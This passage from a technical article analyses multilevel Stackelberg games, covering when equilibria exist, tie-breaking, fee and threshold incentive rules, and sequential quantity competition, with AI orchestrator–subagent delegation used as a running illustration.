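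The top agent's cost is therefore $-x_1$ while $x_1$ is below 1, and it jumps to 0 when $x_1$ reaches 1. The top agent can bring its cost as close to $-1$ as it likes, but no choice of $x_1$ achieves exactly $-1$.

No agent is indifferent in this example. An equilibrium fails to exist because the linking constraint $x_3 = 0$ splits the middle agent's options into two separate points, one of which is available only when $x_1 = 1$. The top agent can reach $(x_1, 0, 0)$ for $x_1 < 1$ and $(1,1,0)$, but not $(1,0,0)$, which would give $-1$. In *Decision Problems in Multilevel Linear Programming*, Sugishita and Carvalho prove that the feasible set of any $k$-level linear program is a union of pieces bounded by weak and strict linear inequalities. A strict inequality, such as $x_1 < 1$ here, can exclude the optimum.

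Their second example has four levels and no linking constraints. Again, all choices lie between 0 and 1.

| Level | Chooses | Minimises | Further constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ | $x_3 - x_1$ | none |
| 2 | $x_2$ | $-x_3$ | $x_2 = 0$ |
| 3 | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | none |
| 4 | $x_4$ | $-x_4$ | $x_4 \le x_3$ and $x_4 \le 2 - x_1 - x_3$ |

Level 4 sets $x_4 = \min\{x_3,\, 2-x_1-x_3\}$, and level 3 wants this to be small. As $x_3$ rises from 0 to 1, the expression first rises and then falls (or only rises, if $x_1 = 0$), so its minimum is at one of the ends. It equals 0 at $x_3 = 0$ and $1 - x_1$ at $x_3 = 1$. If $x_1 < 1$, level 3 chooses 0. If $x_1 = 1$, both ends give 0 and level 3 is indifferent. Level 2 wants $x_3$ to be large, so the tie is broken in favor of $x_3 = 1$. The top agent's cost is again $-x_1$ when $x_1 < 1$ and 0 when $x_1 = 1$, so it can approach $-1$ but not reach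 it. Robert Jeroslow published a similar example in 1985, in which the second player behaves in a more complicated way.

Level 4 serves only to turn two linear constraints into the function $\min\{x_3,\, 2-x_1-x_3\}$, which no single linear cost could express. If we delete level 4 and give level 3 that function as its cost, level 3 makes the same choices as before, and so do the levels above it. The result is a three-level game with fixed compact sets, continuous costs and no linking constraints, in which the top agent still has no best choice.

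### Who benefits from a tie

In the shortened game, level 3 is indifferent between 0 and 1 when $x_1 = 1$. Level 1 prefers 0 and level 2 prefers 1, and the tie is broken in favor of level 2. If it were broken in favor of level 1 instead, $x_1 = 1$ would give level 1 an objective value of exactly $-1$ and the game would have an equilibrium. Level 2 has no decision to make, since $x_2$ must be 0, so it prevents an equilibrium only because the tie-breaking rule takes its preference into account.

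Breaking every tie in the top agent's favour wouldn't solve the general problem, though. Suppose the orchestrator sets the penalty on long reports and bears the cost of $s + \ell$, while the principal prefers long reports. If ties are broken in the principal's favour, the orchestrator wants the smallest positive penalty. No such penalty exists, so now the orchestrator has no best choice.

Game theorists avoid this problem by not fixing a rule in advance. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every agent's choice is optimal after every possible sequence of earlier choices, and how indifferent agents behave is part of the equilibrium. According to He and Sun, several papers between 1985 and 1990 proved that such an equilibrium always exists when agents move one at a time, chance plays no part, and payoffs and available actions vary continuously. Harris (1990), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect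 Equilibrium in Games with Simultaneous Moves*, explains how the proof handles ties. The proof first works backwards to find the paths of play that could be optimal from each point on. It then works forwards, and if an agent deviates from the chosen path, the others continue along whichever of these paths is worst for that agent. Indifferent agents therefore side against whoever deviated, which may be a different agent each time. In the report game, the principal sets no penalty and the indifferent worker writes a short report anyway.

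Three levels alone therefore don't rule out an equilibrium; the fixed tie-breaking rule matters too. But the rule may still be the better description of AI delegation, because the orchestrator writes the worker's instructions and can usually settle a tie by asking for what it wants. The principal has little reason to expect an indifferent worker to side with it against the orchestrator.

### Conditions that restore existence

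Sugishita and Carvalho determine when a linear game with a finite optimal value must have a solution that attains it. The optimal value is finite if some choices satisfy all the constraints and the top agent cannot lower its objective value without limit.

| Levels | Without linking constraints | With linking constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | always attained | always attained |
| 3 | always attained | can fail |
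| 4 or more | can fail | can fail |

Three levels without linking constraints are safe because the top agent's choice only shifts the limits within which the bottom agent optimises. Sugishita and Carvalho prove that the outcomes available to the middle agent then move gradually: when the limits shift a little, every available outcome has another available outcome close by, at a distance at most proportional to the shift. An alternative at the limit therefore has near neighbours all along the sequence, which is what the report game lacked. (Deciding whether a particular game attains its optimum can itself be a hard computational problem.)

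The report game doesn't contradict this result, because the worker's cost $s\ell$ is the product of two agents' choices. Such a cost is linear in the follower's own choice, but Salas warns that the game is linear in the required sense only if the leader's choice doesn't change the follower's cost coefficients.

A game with nonlinear payoffs has an equilibrium if the sets are fixed and compact, the payoffs are continuous, and every agent at level 3 and below always has a unique best response. A unique response changes continuously with the choices above it, because if it jumped, the limit argument would produce two different best responses at the point of the jump. We can therefore substitute the bottom agent's response into the payoffs of everyone above, and those payoffs remain continuous. Repeating this up to level 3 leaves a two-level game between the top two agents, which has an equilibrium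 by the earlier proof. Level 2 may still be indifferent, since it breaks ties in favor of its immediate superior, which is the top agent.

This result requires each level's set of allowed choices to be fixed. In the three-level linear example, no equilibrium existed even though every response was unique, because level 2's allowed choices depended on what the other two levels chose.

Assuming that every agent's cost is strictly convex (it curves upwards everywhere) guarantees uniqueness only for the bottom agent's choice. For payoffs, the equivalent assumption is strict concavity. An agent higher up minimises its cost after taking into account how the agents below will respond, and with those responses included, the cost may no longer be convex.

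For example, let the bottom agent of a four-level game choose $x_4$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $(x_4 - x_3)^2$, where $x_3$ lies between $-1$ and 1. Its response is unique: it copies $x_3$ if $x_3$ is positive and otherwise chooses 0. Let level 3 have the strictly convex cost

$$(x_3+1)^2 + 3(x_4-1)^2.$$

If $x_3$ is negative, $x_4$ is 0 and the lowest cost is 3, at $x_3 = -1$. If $x_3$ is positive, $x_4 = x_3$ and the cost becomes $4x_3^2 - 4x_3 + 4$, whose lowest value is also 3, at $x_3 = 1/2$. So level 3 has two best choices.

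This is enough to cause the earlier failure again. Adding $(1-x_1)x_3$ to level 3's cost, where the top agent chooses $x_1$ between 0 and 1, makes level 3 choose $x_3 = -1$ for every $x_1$ below 1 and leaves it indifferent at $x_1 = 1$. If level 2 prefers a high $x_3$ and the top agent minimises $x_3 - x_1$, the top agent can approach a cost of $-2$ but never reach it. Adding small squared terms to the top two agents' costs would make all four costs strictly convex, but the failure would remain.

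The problem doesn't arise with three levels. The existence result then needs only the bottom agent's optimal choice to be unique, and a strictly convex cost on a convex set of choices ensures this. The longer payment chains avoided the problem because each intermediary's payoff instead stayed strictly concave after the substitution, as the calculation showed directly.

*From Bits to Boardrooms* (Wang and Zhang, 2025) presents BusiAgent, a system that gives language-model agents company roles and models their hierarchy as a multi-level Stackelberg game. Wang and Zhang state that the game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium "under mild conditions". Their proof relies on a single best response at each level, which they derive from strict quasi-concavity, a weaker condition than strict concavity. If the payoffs are strictly quasi-concave only as originally written, the best response is guaranteed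 to be unique only at the bottom level. The derivation works at every level if the payoffs are still strictly quasi-concave after substituting in the lower levels' responses, but that is not a mild condition. The difference matters in their case study, where a task passes down four levels, from a chief executive to a technology officer, a marketing manager and a product manager. It is also unclear what quasi-concavity would mean for agents whose actions are text. The text game has an equilibrium anyway because it is finite, but nothing guarantees that the equilibrium is unique.

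### Approximate equilibrium

When no exact equilibrium exists, the usual fallback is an approximate equilibrium. For a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, this requires each agent's payoff to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best value it could reach or approach, given the choices of the agents above it and the responses of those below.

Sometimes only the top agent needs the tolerance. In the three-level linear example, $x_1 = 1-\varepsilon$ gives a cost of $-1+\varepsilon$, and both lower agents respond optimally. *On Stability in Optimistic Bilevel Optimization* (2024) states the general principle for two levels that if the leader's cost is bounded below, a near-optimal solution exists for any positive tolerance, though finding one can be difficult.

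In deeper games, a middle agent may have no best choice. If the report game had a regulator above the principal, for instance, the principal would still have no best penalty, so the regulator would have to anticipate an optimal response that doesn't exist. Letting only the regulator settle for a nearly optimal choice wouldn't help. Sugishita and Carvalho describe a version in which the agent at every level can make any choice within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. If payoffs are bounded and the agents' sets of choices are fixed and non-empty, this approximate equilibrium always exists, because each agent in turn can get as close as it likes to its best value. The top agent then has to allow for nearly indifferent followers as well as exactly indifferent ones.

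Rounding also restores existence, but the equilibrium then depends on the size of the steps. If the principal can set the penalty only in steps of 0.01, the report game is finite in the penalty and the principal's best choice is 0.01. With steps of 0.001, it is 0.001. The equilibrium penalty is always one step above zero, and at zero the principal's cost would be 1. So when a continuous model has no equilibrium, the best choice in the finite system it approximates may depend on the step size, and a small error in one direction can greatly increase the principal's cost.

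### Several leaders on one level

So far, one agent has moved at a time. If several agents share a level and lead the same followers, as the competing charging companies did in the previous section, their choices must also form a Nash equilibrium with one another. Such an equilibrium may not exist, even when there are only two levels and the follower's response is always unique.

Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2014), in *An Existence Result for Hierarchical Stackelberg v/s Stackelberg Games*, discuss an example by Jong-Shi Pang and Masao Fukushima. Two leaders choose $a_1$ and $a_2$ between 0 and 1, and a follower responds with $y = \max\{0,\, 1-a_1-a_2\}$. The leaders can represent two orchestrators contributing to a task of size 1, and the follower a subagent that does whatever is left over. Leader 1 minimises $\tfrac12 a_1 + y$, and leader 2 minimises $-\tfrac12 a_2 - y$.

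Leader 1 would rather do the remaining work itself than leave it to the subagent, so it chooses $a_1 = 1 - a_2$. Leader 2 benefits from its own work and even more from the subagent's. It chooses $a_2 = 0$ and lets the subagent work if $a_1$ is below one half, but chooses $a_2 = 1$ if $a_1$ is above one half, because too little work is then left for the subagent. At exactly one half, it is indifferent between 0 and 1 and prefers either to anything in between.

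So in any equilibrium $a_2$ would have to be 0 or 1. But if $a_2 = 0$, leader 1 chooses 1, and leader 2 wants to switch to 1. If $a_2 = 1$, leader 1 chooses 0, and leader 2 wants to switch back to 0.

The standard existence theorems for Nash equilibrium assume that a player's set of best responses is convex, meaning it includes everything between any two of its members. Leader 2's set at $a_1 = \tfrac12$ contains only the two endpoints, so it is not convex. Kulkarni and Shanbhag explain that this is typical, because a leader's problem usually stops being convex once it includes the followers' response. If the followers can have several equilibria, the leaders' best responses may also be discontinuous.

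A common approach is to assume that the followers' equilibrium is unique, substitute it into the leaders' problems and study the ordinary Nash game that remains. *A method for multi-leader-multi-follower games by smoothing the followers' response function* (2023) proves existence this way, and *A Regularized Nikaido-Isoda Function Approach to Multi-Leader-Follower Games* (2026) describes the same reduction. But uniqueness alone doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, as the Pang–Fukushima game shows. The leaders' problems must also be well behaved after the substitution.

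Kulkarni and Shanbhag drop the uniqueness assumption and restrict the leaders' costs instead. Write $a$ for the list of all the leaders' choices and $y$ for the followers' response. They assume that leader $i$'s cost has the form

$$c_i(a,y) = \phi_i(a) + h(a,y),$$

where $h$ is the same for every leader. They also assume that there is a single function $\pi(a)$, called a potential, such that whenever one leader changes its choice alone, $\pi$ changes by exactly as much as that leader's $\phi_i$. They call such a game quasi-potential. Leaders may disagree about their own choices, but they have to agree about the followers' behaviour.

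Now consider a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{a,\,y}\; \pi(a) + h(a,y) \quad \text{where } y \text{ is an equilibrium response to } a.$$

Any minimum of $\pi + h$ is an equilibrium among the leaders, because if a leader could reduce its cost by changing its own choice and expecting a different response, $\pi + h$ would fall by the same amount. A minimum exists if the costs are continuous and the set of possible pairs $(a,y)$ is non-empty and compact, as in the two-level proof.

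The Pang–Fukushima game violates the assumption because one leader's cost contains $+y$ and the other's $-y$. If both contain $-y$, the single problem has its minimum at $a_1 = a_2 = 0$, where the follower does all the work, and this point is an equilibrium. Kulkarni and Shanbhag point out that the leaders' problems in this version still aren't convex, so the standard theorems don't show that it exists.

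Their motivating application is a communication network. Each user chooses how much data to send, and a network manager then allocates capacity. Users value their own traffic differently, but each bears the full harm from congestion, so $h$ is the same for all. Orchestrators that share a pool of subagents might fit this description if delays affect them all equally. They wouldn't fit if one aimed to keep the pool free for urgent work and another aimed to keep it busy.

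When there are several optimistic leaders, each expects the followers to break ties in its own favour, so two leaders could expect different responses from the same follower. In the equilibrium that Kulkarni and Shanbhag construct, all leaders expect the same response from each follower. For pessimistic leaders, Kulkarni and Shanbhag prove only that a solution of the corresponding min-max problem would be an equilibrium, but this problem may have no solution.

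Letting the leaders randomise can also restore an equilibrium. In the Pang–Fukushima game, leader 1 can choose one half while leader 2 picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, and neither can do better on average by changing its strategy. But randomising can fail when the agents below the leaders also share a level.

Harris shows this with a game about a dog race. Two gamblers each choose how much to contribute to an injection that both greyhounds receive. The greyhounds then choose their finishing times, and two referees each name a winner. A gambler's payoff is 1 if both referees name its dog and $-1$ otherwise, minus its contribution. If the total contribution is positive, the greyhounds randomise their times, so ties practically never happen, the referees agree, and each dog wins half the time. Each gambler then expects to lose just its contribution, so it would rather contribute less. But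 if nobody contributes, the dogs always tie and each referee is indifferent. Without a random result to coordinate on, the referees can't give each gambler an even chance and still always agree. At least one gambler therefore expects less than 0 and would rather contribute a tiny amount so that the greyhounds randomise again.

Harris's game has three stages with two players in each, and He and Sun cite a later example with only two stages, so an equilibrium can fail to exist even with just two leaders above two followers. Letting the referees toss a public coin restores the equilibrium, and Harris proves that public random signals guarantee one in a very large class of games. He and Sun show that chance events within the game can also guarantee an equilibrium, provided that no single outcome of these events ever has positive probability.

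## What changes when a superior commits to a rule?

So far, each superior has committed to a single choice, such as a rate or a penalty. It can also commit to a rule that sets how its later action will depend on the subordinate's work. For example, an orchestrating agent might tell a subagent that it will accept the code if every test passes and will otherwise give the task to someone else.

A reverse Stackelberg strategy, which engineers also call an incentive strategy, is a rule that gives a leader's action as a function of its followers' actions. With three levels, the top agent announces a rule $x_1 = \gamma_1(x_2,x_3)$. The middle agent, knowing this rule, announces its own, $x_2 = \gamma_2(x_3)$. The bottom agent then chooses $x_3$, which determines $x_2$ and then $x_1$. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, point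 out that the leader is the one who announces first, even if it acts last.

Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, use a small two-player example. The leader chooses $x_L$, the follower chooses $x_F$, and each wants to keep its own cost low:

$$c_L = x_L^2 + (x_F-5)^2, \qquad c_F = x_L^2 + x_F^2 - x_Lx_F.$$

The leader's cost is 0 at its ideal outcome, $x_L = 0$ and $x_F = 5$. If the leader commits to a number, the follower responds with $x_F = x_L/2$, so if the leader commits to 0, the follower also chooses 0. The leader's best number is 2, which gives it a cost of 20. Now suppose it instead announces the rule $x_L = 2x_F - 10$. The follower's cost becomes $3x_F^2 - 30x_F + 100$, which is lowest at $x_F = 5$. The rule then sets $x_L = 0$, so the leader gets its ideal outcome, but the follower's cost is 25, compared with 3 when the leader commits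 to 2.

When a leader commits to a rule instead of a fixed number, the follower can no longer take the leader's action as given, because changing its own choice also changes the leader's action. The leader can therefore make every departure from the target unattractive to the follower. Ho and colleagues recount that researchers long considered such problems difficult, until several groups independently found solutions around 1980. To their surprise, some of these solutions gave the leader as much as it could have obtained with the follower's full cooperation.

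Committing to a rule can also restore an equilibrium when committing to a number leaves none. In the report game of the previous section, the principal had no best penalty. If it instead announces that the penalty per unit will equal the report's length $\ell$, the worker's cost is $\ell^2$ and its only best choice is $\ell = 0$. The principal's cost is then exactly 0, which it could previously approach but never reach.

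### The payment chain with a fee

In the payment chain, the principal and the intermediary each offered a rate per unit. A rate is already a simple rule, since the payment depends on output, but a single rate determines both how much the worker produces and how the agents divide the proceeds. By adding a fixed fee, a superior can set the two separately.

Suppose the principal gives the intermediary the full value of the output, $x$, minus a fee of 1/2, and the intermediary offers the worker the same terms. The worker's payoff is

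$$x - \tfrac12 - \tfrac{x^2}{2},$$

so it produces $x = 1$, the efficient output, instead of 1/4. The principal collects 1/2 instead of 1/8.

The intermediary passes the terms on because it can't do better. After the principal's fee, the intermediary and the worker have $x - x^2/2 - 1/2$ to share, which is 0 when output $x$ is 1 and negative otherwise. Both end up with nothing, so a careful principal would charge slightly less to give them a reason to take part.

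The principal and the intermediary both have to charge the fee. If the intermediary can offer only a rate, it still pays the worker half of what it receives per unit. If only the intermediary can charge a fee, the principal still keeps half of each unit's value.

| Who can charge a fee | Output | Principal | Intermediary | Worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 7/32 |
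| Principal only | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Intermediary only | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Both | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each fee removes one halving of output. In a longer chain, if every level passes the terms on, output is 1 and the principal gets 1/2 regardless of the number of levels.

These terms work only if the agents below can pay when output is zero. A worker that accepts them and then produces nothing owes 1/2. The principal gets 1/2 whatever happens, so the agents below bear all the risk of failure. A negative score is easy to assign if an AI agent's payoff is a training score, but if the payoff is a token budget, the agent may have no tokens to take back.

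A threshold rule avoids this problem. The principal could pay 1/2 for an output of at least 1 and nothing for less, and the intermediary could do the same. Nobody pays upwards, and the worker again produces 1. But the principal now has to know the efficient output. If the worker's cost were $x^2/4$ rather than $x^2/2$, the efficient output would be 2. A worker facing the fee would produce 2 without being told, while a worker facing the threshold would stop at 1.

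The worker's freedom to refuse limits the fee. Groot and colleagues note that contract theory, the branch of economics that studies such agreements, normally includes this freedom, whereas most reverse Stackelberg models don't. In those models, a leader can raise its followers' costs without the followers leaving.

### The geometry of a rule

*Static multilevel reverse Stackelberg games* (Worku, Tsegaw and Kassa, 2022) works out when a leader can reach its ideal outcome, its target, through a middle agent, using rules that are linear apart from a constant. Let $W_2$ be the set of outcomes that the middle agent likes at least as well as the target. The leader's rule restricts the middle agent to outcomes on the rule's graph. If the graph contained a second point of $W_2$, the middle agent could choose that point and be no worse off. So the graph must touch $W_2$ only at the target.

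In one of their examples, the agents have the costs

$$\begin{aligned} c_1 &= (x_1-2)^2+(x_2-1)^2+(x_3-3)^2,\\ c_2 &= (x_1-1)^2+x_2^2+x_3^2,\\ c_3 &= x_1^2+(x_2-2)^2+x_3^2. \end{aligned}$$

Each cost is the squared distance from that agent's favourite point. The leader's target is $(2,1,3)$ and the middle agent's favourite is $(1,0,0)$, so $W_2$ is a ball around $(1,0,0)$ with the target on its surface. Exactly one plane touches the ball there:

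$$x_1 = 12 - x_2 - 3x_3.$$

This is the leader's rule. The target is the point on the plane closest to $(1,0,0)$, so the middle agent now wants the target too.

To get there, the middle agent needs the bottom agent to choose 3. It substitutes the leader's rule into $c_3$, which leaves a cost that depends only on $x_2$ and $x_3$, and repeats the construction one dimension lower. The line that touches the bottom agent's set at $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 3$ is $x_2 = 4 - x_3$. Under both rules, the bottom agent's cost is

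$$(8-2x_3)^2 + (2-x_3)^2 + x_3^2,$$

which is lowest at $x_3 = 3$. The two rules then give $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 = 2$.

If the agents could commit only to numbers, the bottom agent would choose 0, the middle agent 0 and the leader 2.

| | Outcome $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ | Leader's cost | Middle agent's cost | Bottom agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | (2, 0, 0) | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Rules | (2, 1, 3) | 0 | 11 | 14 |

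The leader's action is the same in both rows. What moves the others is how it would have changed had they chosen differently.

Worku and colleagues prove that such a pair of rules exists if the following conditions hold.

- The set $W_2$ is convex and curves strictly near the target, and so does the corresponding set for the bottom agent once the leader's rule is in place. If the surface were flat there, the graph could touch it along a whole stretch and leave the follower indifferent.
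- The followers' costs are differentiable at the target, so each surface has a single tangent plane.
- A small change in the leader's action changes the middle agent's cost at the target. If it didn't, the tangent plane would run parallel to the leader's axis, and no function of $x_2$ and $x_3$ has such a graph.
- The middle agent can respond in kind. It must be able to announce a rule of its own, and its action must affect the bottom agent's cost after the leader's rule has been substituted in.
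- The agents' actions have no upper or lower limits.

The leader doesn't need to influence the bottom agent directly, because the middle agent's rule can do so instead. The construction extends to more levels because a linear rule preserves the convexity of the sets below, so each agent in turn can build its rule the same way.

Earlier work on three levels assumed strictly convex costs. Worku and colleagues also allow cases where the set of outcomes the follower likes at least as well as the target isn't convex. They require the target to be an exposed point of the set's convex hull, which is the smallest convex set containing all those outcomes. This means that some plane touches the hull only at the target. A target inside a dent in the set's surface fails this test, because any plane through it also passes through other outcomes in the set. A curved rule might still work there, but Worku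 and colleagues leave nonlinear rules to future research.

Limits on actions make the problem harder because the rule must prescribe a permissible action after every possible response, including responses that no sensible follower would make. In the example, the leader's action turns negative if the middle agent chooses 1 and the bottom agent chooses more than 11/3. If the leader's action can't be negative, as with a budget, the leader can't announce this rule. The fee in the payment chain has the same problem when agents can't pay at zero output.

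A leader that controls several quantities may have infinitely many rules to choose from. Worku and colleagues give an example in which the leader sets two numbers, and two coefficients of its rule are left free. The leader could choose those coefficients to keep its rule within the limits, or to reduce its own loss if a follower departs from the target.

### Rules under uncertainty

The bottom agent often knows less about the situation than its superiors do, and the leader may not see what each follower did. Başar (1989), in *Stochastic Incentive Problems with Partial Dynamic Information and Multiple Levels of Hierarchy*, analyses three agents who each have partial information about an unknown state of the world. The middle agent sees the bottom agent's action, but the leader sees only a weighted sum of the two,

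$$m = k_2x_2 + k_3x_3,$$

where the weights $k_2$ and $k_3$ are random. The leader knows their values when it acts. Its followers know only how likely each value is.

Başar shows that, under certain conditions on the payoffs and the random variables, the leader can still get exactly the behaviour it wants. Its rule is

$$x_1 = x_1^d - Q\,(m - m^d),$$

where $d$ marks a target value and $Q$ is the strength of the response, which can depend on everything the leader knows, including the weights. The middle agent then uses a similar rule to steer the bottom agent.

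The random weights help the leader because it has only one measurement, $m$, with which to shape the middle agent's incentives about both its own action and the bottom agent's. With fixed weights, changing the average strength of the leader's response would change both incentives in the same proportion, and a strength that suits one would generally be wrong for the other. With random weights, the leader can respond more strongly when $m$ mainly reflects the middle agent's action than when it mainly reflects the bottom agent's. Başar finds it perhaps ironic that the leader does better when its followers can predict less about the consequences of their actions.

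In Başar's example, a government is the only buyer of a product and sets its price, with a state enterprise in the middle and a private firm at the bottom. The private firm's profit depends on the price and its own output, but not directly on the state enterprise's output. The state enterprise can still steer the firm by changing its own output, because the government sets the price in response to their combined output.

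Başar notes that the target can be a compromise that takes everyone's welfare into account instead of the leader's favourite outcome, and the same kind of rule will enforce it. In AI delegation, a principal could therefore use a rule to protect the agents or people further down as well as to extract more from them.

In *Three-Level Multi-Leader-Follower Incentive Stackelberg Differential Game with H∞ Constraint*, Xiang and Shi (2025) study a system that changes continuously over time, with one agent at the top, two in the middle and three at the bottom. They compare the agents to a company's chairman, general managers and department heads. The system is subject to random noise and to a disturbance that none of the agents can observe. Xiang and Shi solve the game in three stages.

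1. The top agent works out what it would like everyone to do if the disturbance were as harmful as possible. Xiang and Shi treat the disturbance as an extra player that gains from the top agent's costs but pays for its own size.
2. The top agent announces a rule that depends on the state of the system and the actions below. It chooses the coefficients so that the Nash equilibrium between the two managers matches the plan.
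3. The managers announce rules to the three department heads, again so that the heads' Nash equilibrium matches the plan.

This combines rules with several agents on each level, a case Worku and colleagues leave open. The guarantee is weaker, though. The rules exist if certain coupled equations have a solution, but the theorems don't give conditions under which a solution exists. The rules' coefficients also depend on the system's starting state, so a rule designed for one starting state may fail from another.

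The numerical example also raises doubts. It calculates only the top agent's rule, and the rule's coefficients are complex numbers. The paper plots their absolute values. The imaginary parts cancel as long as everyone follows the plan, but if a manager departed from it, the rule would generally prescribe a complex action, which makes no sense for something like a budget. Someone must also give the algorithm the coefficients' final values in advance, which Xiang and Shi acknowledge is a drawback.

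### What the leader must know, see and carry out

These results give the leader a lot of power, but they require it to know its followers' payoffs well enough to find the tangent plane. A wrong estimate tilts the plane and moves the followers away from the target. A modest error needn't do much harm, though. In the two-player example, suppose the leader doesn't know that the follower's true cost contains $1.2x_F^2$ instead of $x_F^2$. Under the same rule, the follower chooses about 4.7 instead of 5, and the leader's cost is about 0.5, still far below the 20 it could get by committing to a number.

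When several rules reach the target, the leader can also pick one that is less sensitive to such errors, as Başar suggests. Another response is to learn the payoffs. *Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation* (2013) combines a two-level incentive problem with estimating what the follower wants. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) prove that their method brings players who learn by trial and error to the leader's target faster by a constant factor, with high probability.

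Planning can be computationally hard when the superior is uncertain about the agent's payoffs. In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020), the principal knows only that the agent's reward function belongs to a finite list, and wants the cheapest series of incentives that produces the desired behaviour. This problem is PSPACE-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist, although some restricted versions are easier.

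Followers may also know things about the task that the leader doesn't. Ho and colleagues give the example of a government planning a public project. If the government divides the cost in proportion to the benefit each participant reports, participants will understate their benefit, and the government can't check. But it can announce in advance a rule for how the project will depend on the reports, chosen so that it is in each participant's interest to report honestly.

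A rule must also depend on something the leader can observe. Groot and colleagues cite the objection that a leader in a real system seldom has access to its followers' decisions, which is why some researchers use rules based on the state of the system instead. Başar's leader needs to observe only a weighted sum of the followers' actions, but it must know the weights exactly and see the same signals as its followers. Başar says the result fails if the observation is noisy, and that the leader could then hope at best for approximate results over many repetitions. An orchestrating agent usually sees the work a subagent returns but not necessarily how carefully the subagent did it, so these limits on observation probably matter in practice.

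Finally, the followers have to believe the rule. The leader acts last, and by then it may prefer to do something else. Suppose the bottom agent in the three-level example ignores the target and chooses 0. The two rules then require $x_2 = 4$ and $x_1 = 8$, which gives the leader a cost of 54. If the leader broke its rule and chose 2, its cost would be only 18. A bottom agent that expects this will not believe the rule.

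Ho and colleagues raise this problem for severe penalties, which can hurt the leader as much as the follower. *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers* (2014) describes an extreme case, in which the leader keeps to the agreed plan until a follower departs from it and then switches to punishment. Ho and colleagues prefer linear rules, whose response grows with the size of the departure. In the three-level example, if the bottom agent misses the target by 0.1, the leader loses 0.06 by following its rule and 0.02 by abandoning it, and a difference of 0.04 gives it little reason to abandon the rule. For large departures the leader is still tempted to do so, and a linear rule then depends on commitment just as a threat does.

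Software may make it easier for a superior to commit to a rule. If a fixed script scores a subagent's work as soon as it arrives, the score follows the announced rule even when the orchestrator would rather be lenient. This helps only if the orchestrator can't edit the script afterwards and the subagent knows this.

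## Does the order of decisions matter?

The previous sections took the order of decisions as given, but in many AI systems the designer can choose it. For example, one agent could set the structure of a program before or after another writes the tests. Economists have long studied how order affects outcomes in markets where firms choose their output one after another.

### The sequential quantity game

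Suppose $n$ firms sell the same product and have no costs. If they produce $Q$ units in total, the price is $1-Q$. Firm 1 chooses its quantity $q_1$, firm 2 sees it and chooses $q_2$, and so on up to firm $n$.

With three firms, backward induction starts with firm 3, which maximises $q_3(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$. Its best choice is half of the market left by the other two, $q_3 = (1-q_1-q_2)/2$, and the price equals the other half. Firm 2 therefore expects a profit of $q_2(1-q_1-q_2)/2$. Firm 3's presence halves firm 2's profit from any given quantity, so firm 2's best choice is still $q_2 = (1-q_1)/2$. By the same reasoning, firm 1 expects $q_1(1-q_1)/4$ and chooses $1/2$. The firms produce 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the price is 1/8, and the profits are 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64.

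In general, firm $i$ produces $1/2^i$, the price is $1/2^n$ and the first mover earns $1/2^{n+1}$. If all the firms choose at the same time, each produces $1/(n+1)$ and earns $1/(n+1)^2$.

| Firms | First mover in a chain | Each firm, all choosing at once | One leader, the rest choosing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/9 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 1/32 | 1/25 | 1/16 |

When firms choose one after another, the first earns more than it would in simultaneous play if there are two firms, the same if there are three, and less if there are four. The last column shows that leading does not itself cause this loss, since a single leader above three equal followers earns 1/16, compared with 1/25 in simultaneous play. Such a leader can't earn less than in simultaneous play, because it can always commit to the quantity it would have chosen there, and its followers will then respond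 with theirs.

The first mover in a chain of four doesn't have this option. If it commits to 1/5, its quantity in simultaneous play, firm 2 also acts as a leader and takes half of what remains, 2/5, rather than 1/5. Firm 3 then takes 1/5 and firm 4 takes 1/10. The price falls to 1/10, and the first mover earns 1/50. Each firm in the middle expands because it expects the firms below it to produce less in response, and the resulting low price hurts every firm, including the first mover.

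The payment chain from earlier has the same arithmetic, with margins in place of quantities and output in place of the price. A principal with three intermediaries therefore earns less by going first (1/32) than it would if all four set their margins at once (1/25).

The first mover's output of 1/2 doesn't depend on how many firms follow. In *On hierarchical competition in oligopoly*, Julien, Musy and Saidi (2012) trace this to linear demand, constant marginal costs, and the same marginal cost for every firm. Under these conditions, each later stage multiplies a leader's profit by a constant, as firm 3 did to firm 2's profit. They also prove that all three conditions are necessary when costs are positive. The exact point at which leading stops being an advantage is therefore specific to this example.

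The first section's guarantee for leaders who can randomise covers only two-player games. In *Leadership Games with Convex Strategy Sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2009) report that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

Even with two players, the follower can do better than the leader. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, recount a 1985 result by Esther Gal-Or that the first mover earns more if the follower responds to a higher choice by lowering its own, and the second mover earns more if the follower responds by raising its own. Firms usually respond the first way when they choose quantities and the second way when they choose prices. Suppose two firms set prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, with firm 1 selling $1-p_1+p_2$ units and firm 2 selling $1-p_2+p_1$. If they choose at the same time, both charge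 1 and earn 1. If firm 1 leads, it charges 3/2 and firm 2 charges 5/4. Firm 1 then earns 9/8 and firm 2 earns 25/16, so both gain from choosing in sequence, but each would rather go second.

### Firms that delegate to managers

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos add a round before the quantity game. Each firm has an owner and a manager. The owners first choose, simultaneously and publicly, an incentive rate $a_i$ of zero or more. The managers then choose quantities in sequence, and manager $i$ maximises the firm's profit plus $a_iq_i$. A positive rate makes the manager care about volume as well as profit. The owner cares only about profit, so delegating here means giving the manager a different objective from the owner's.

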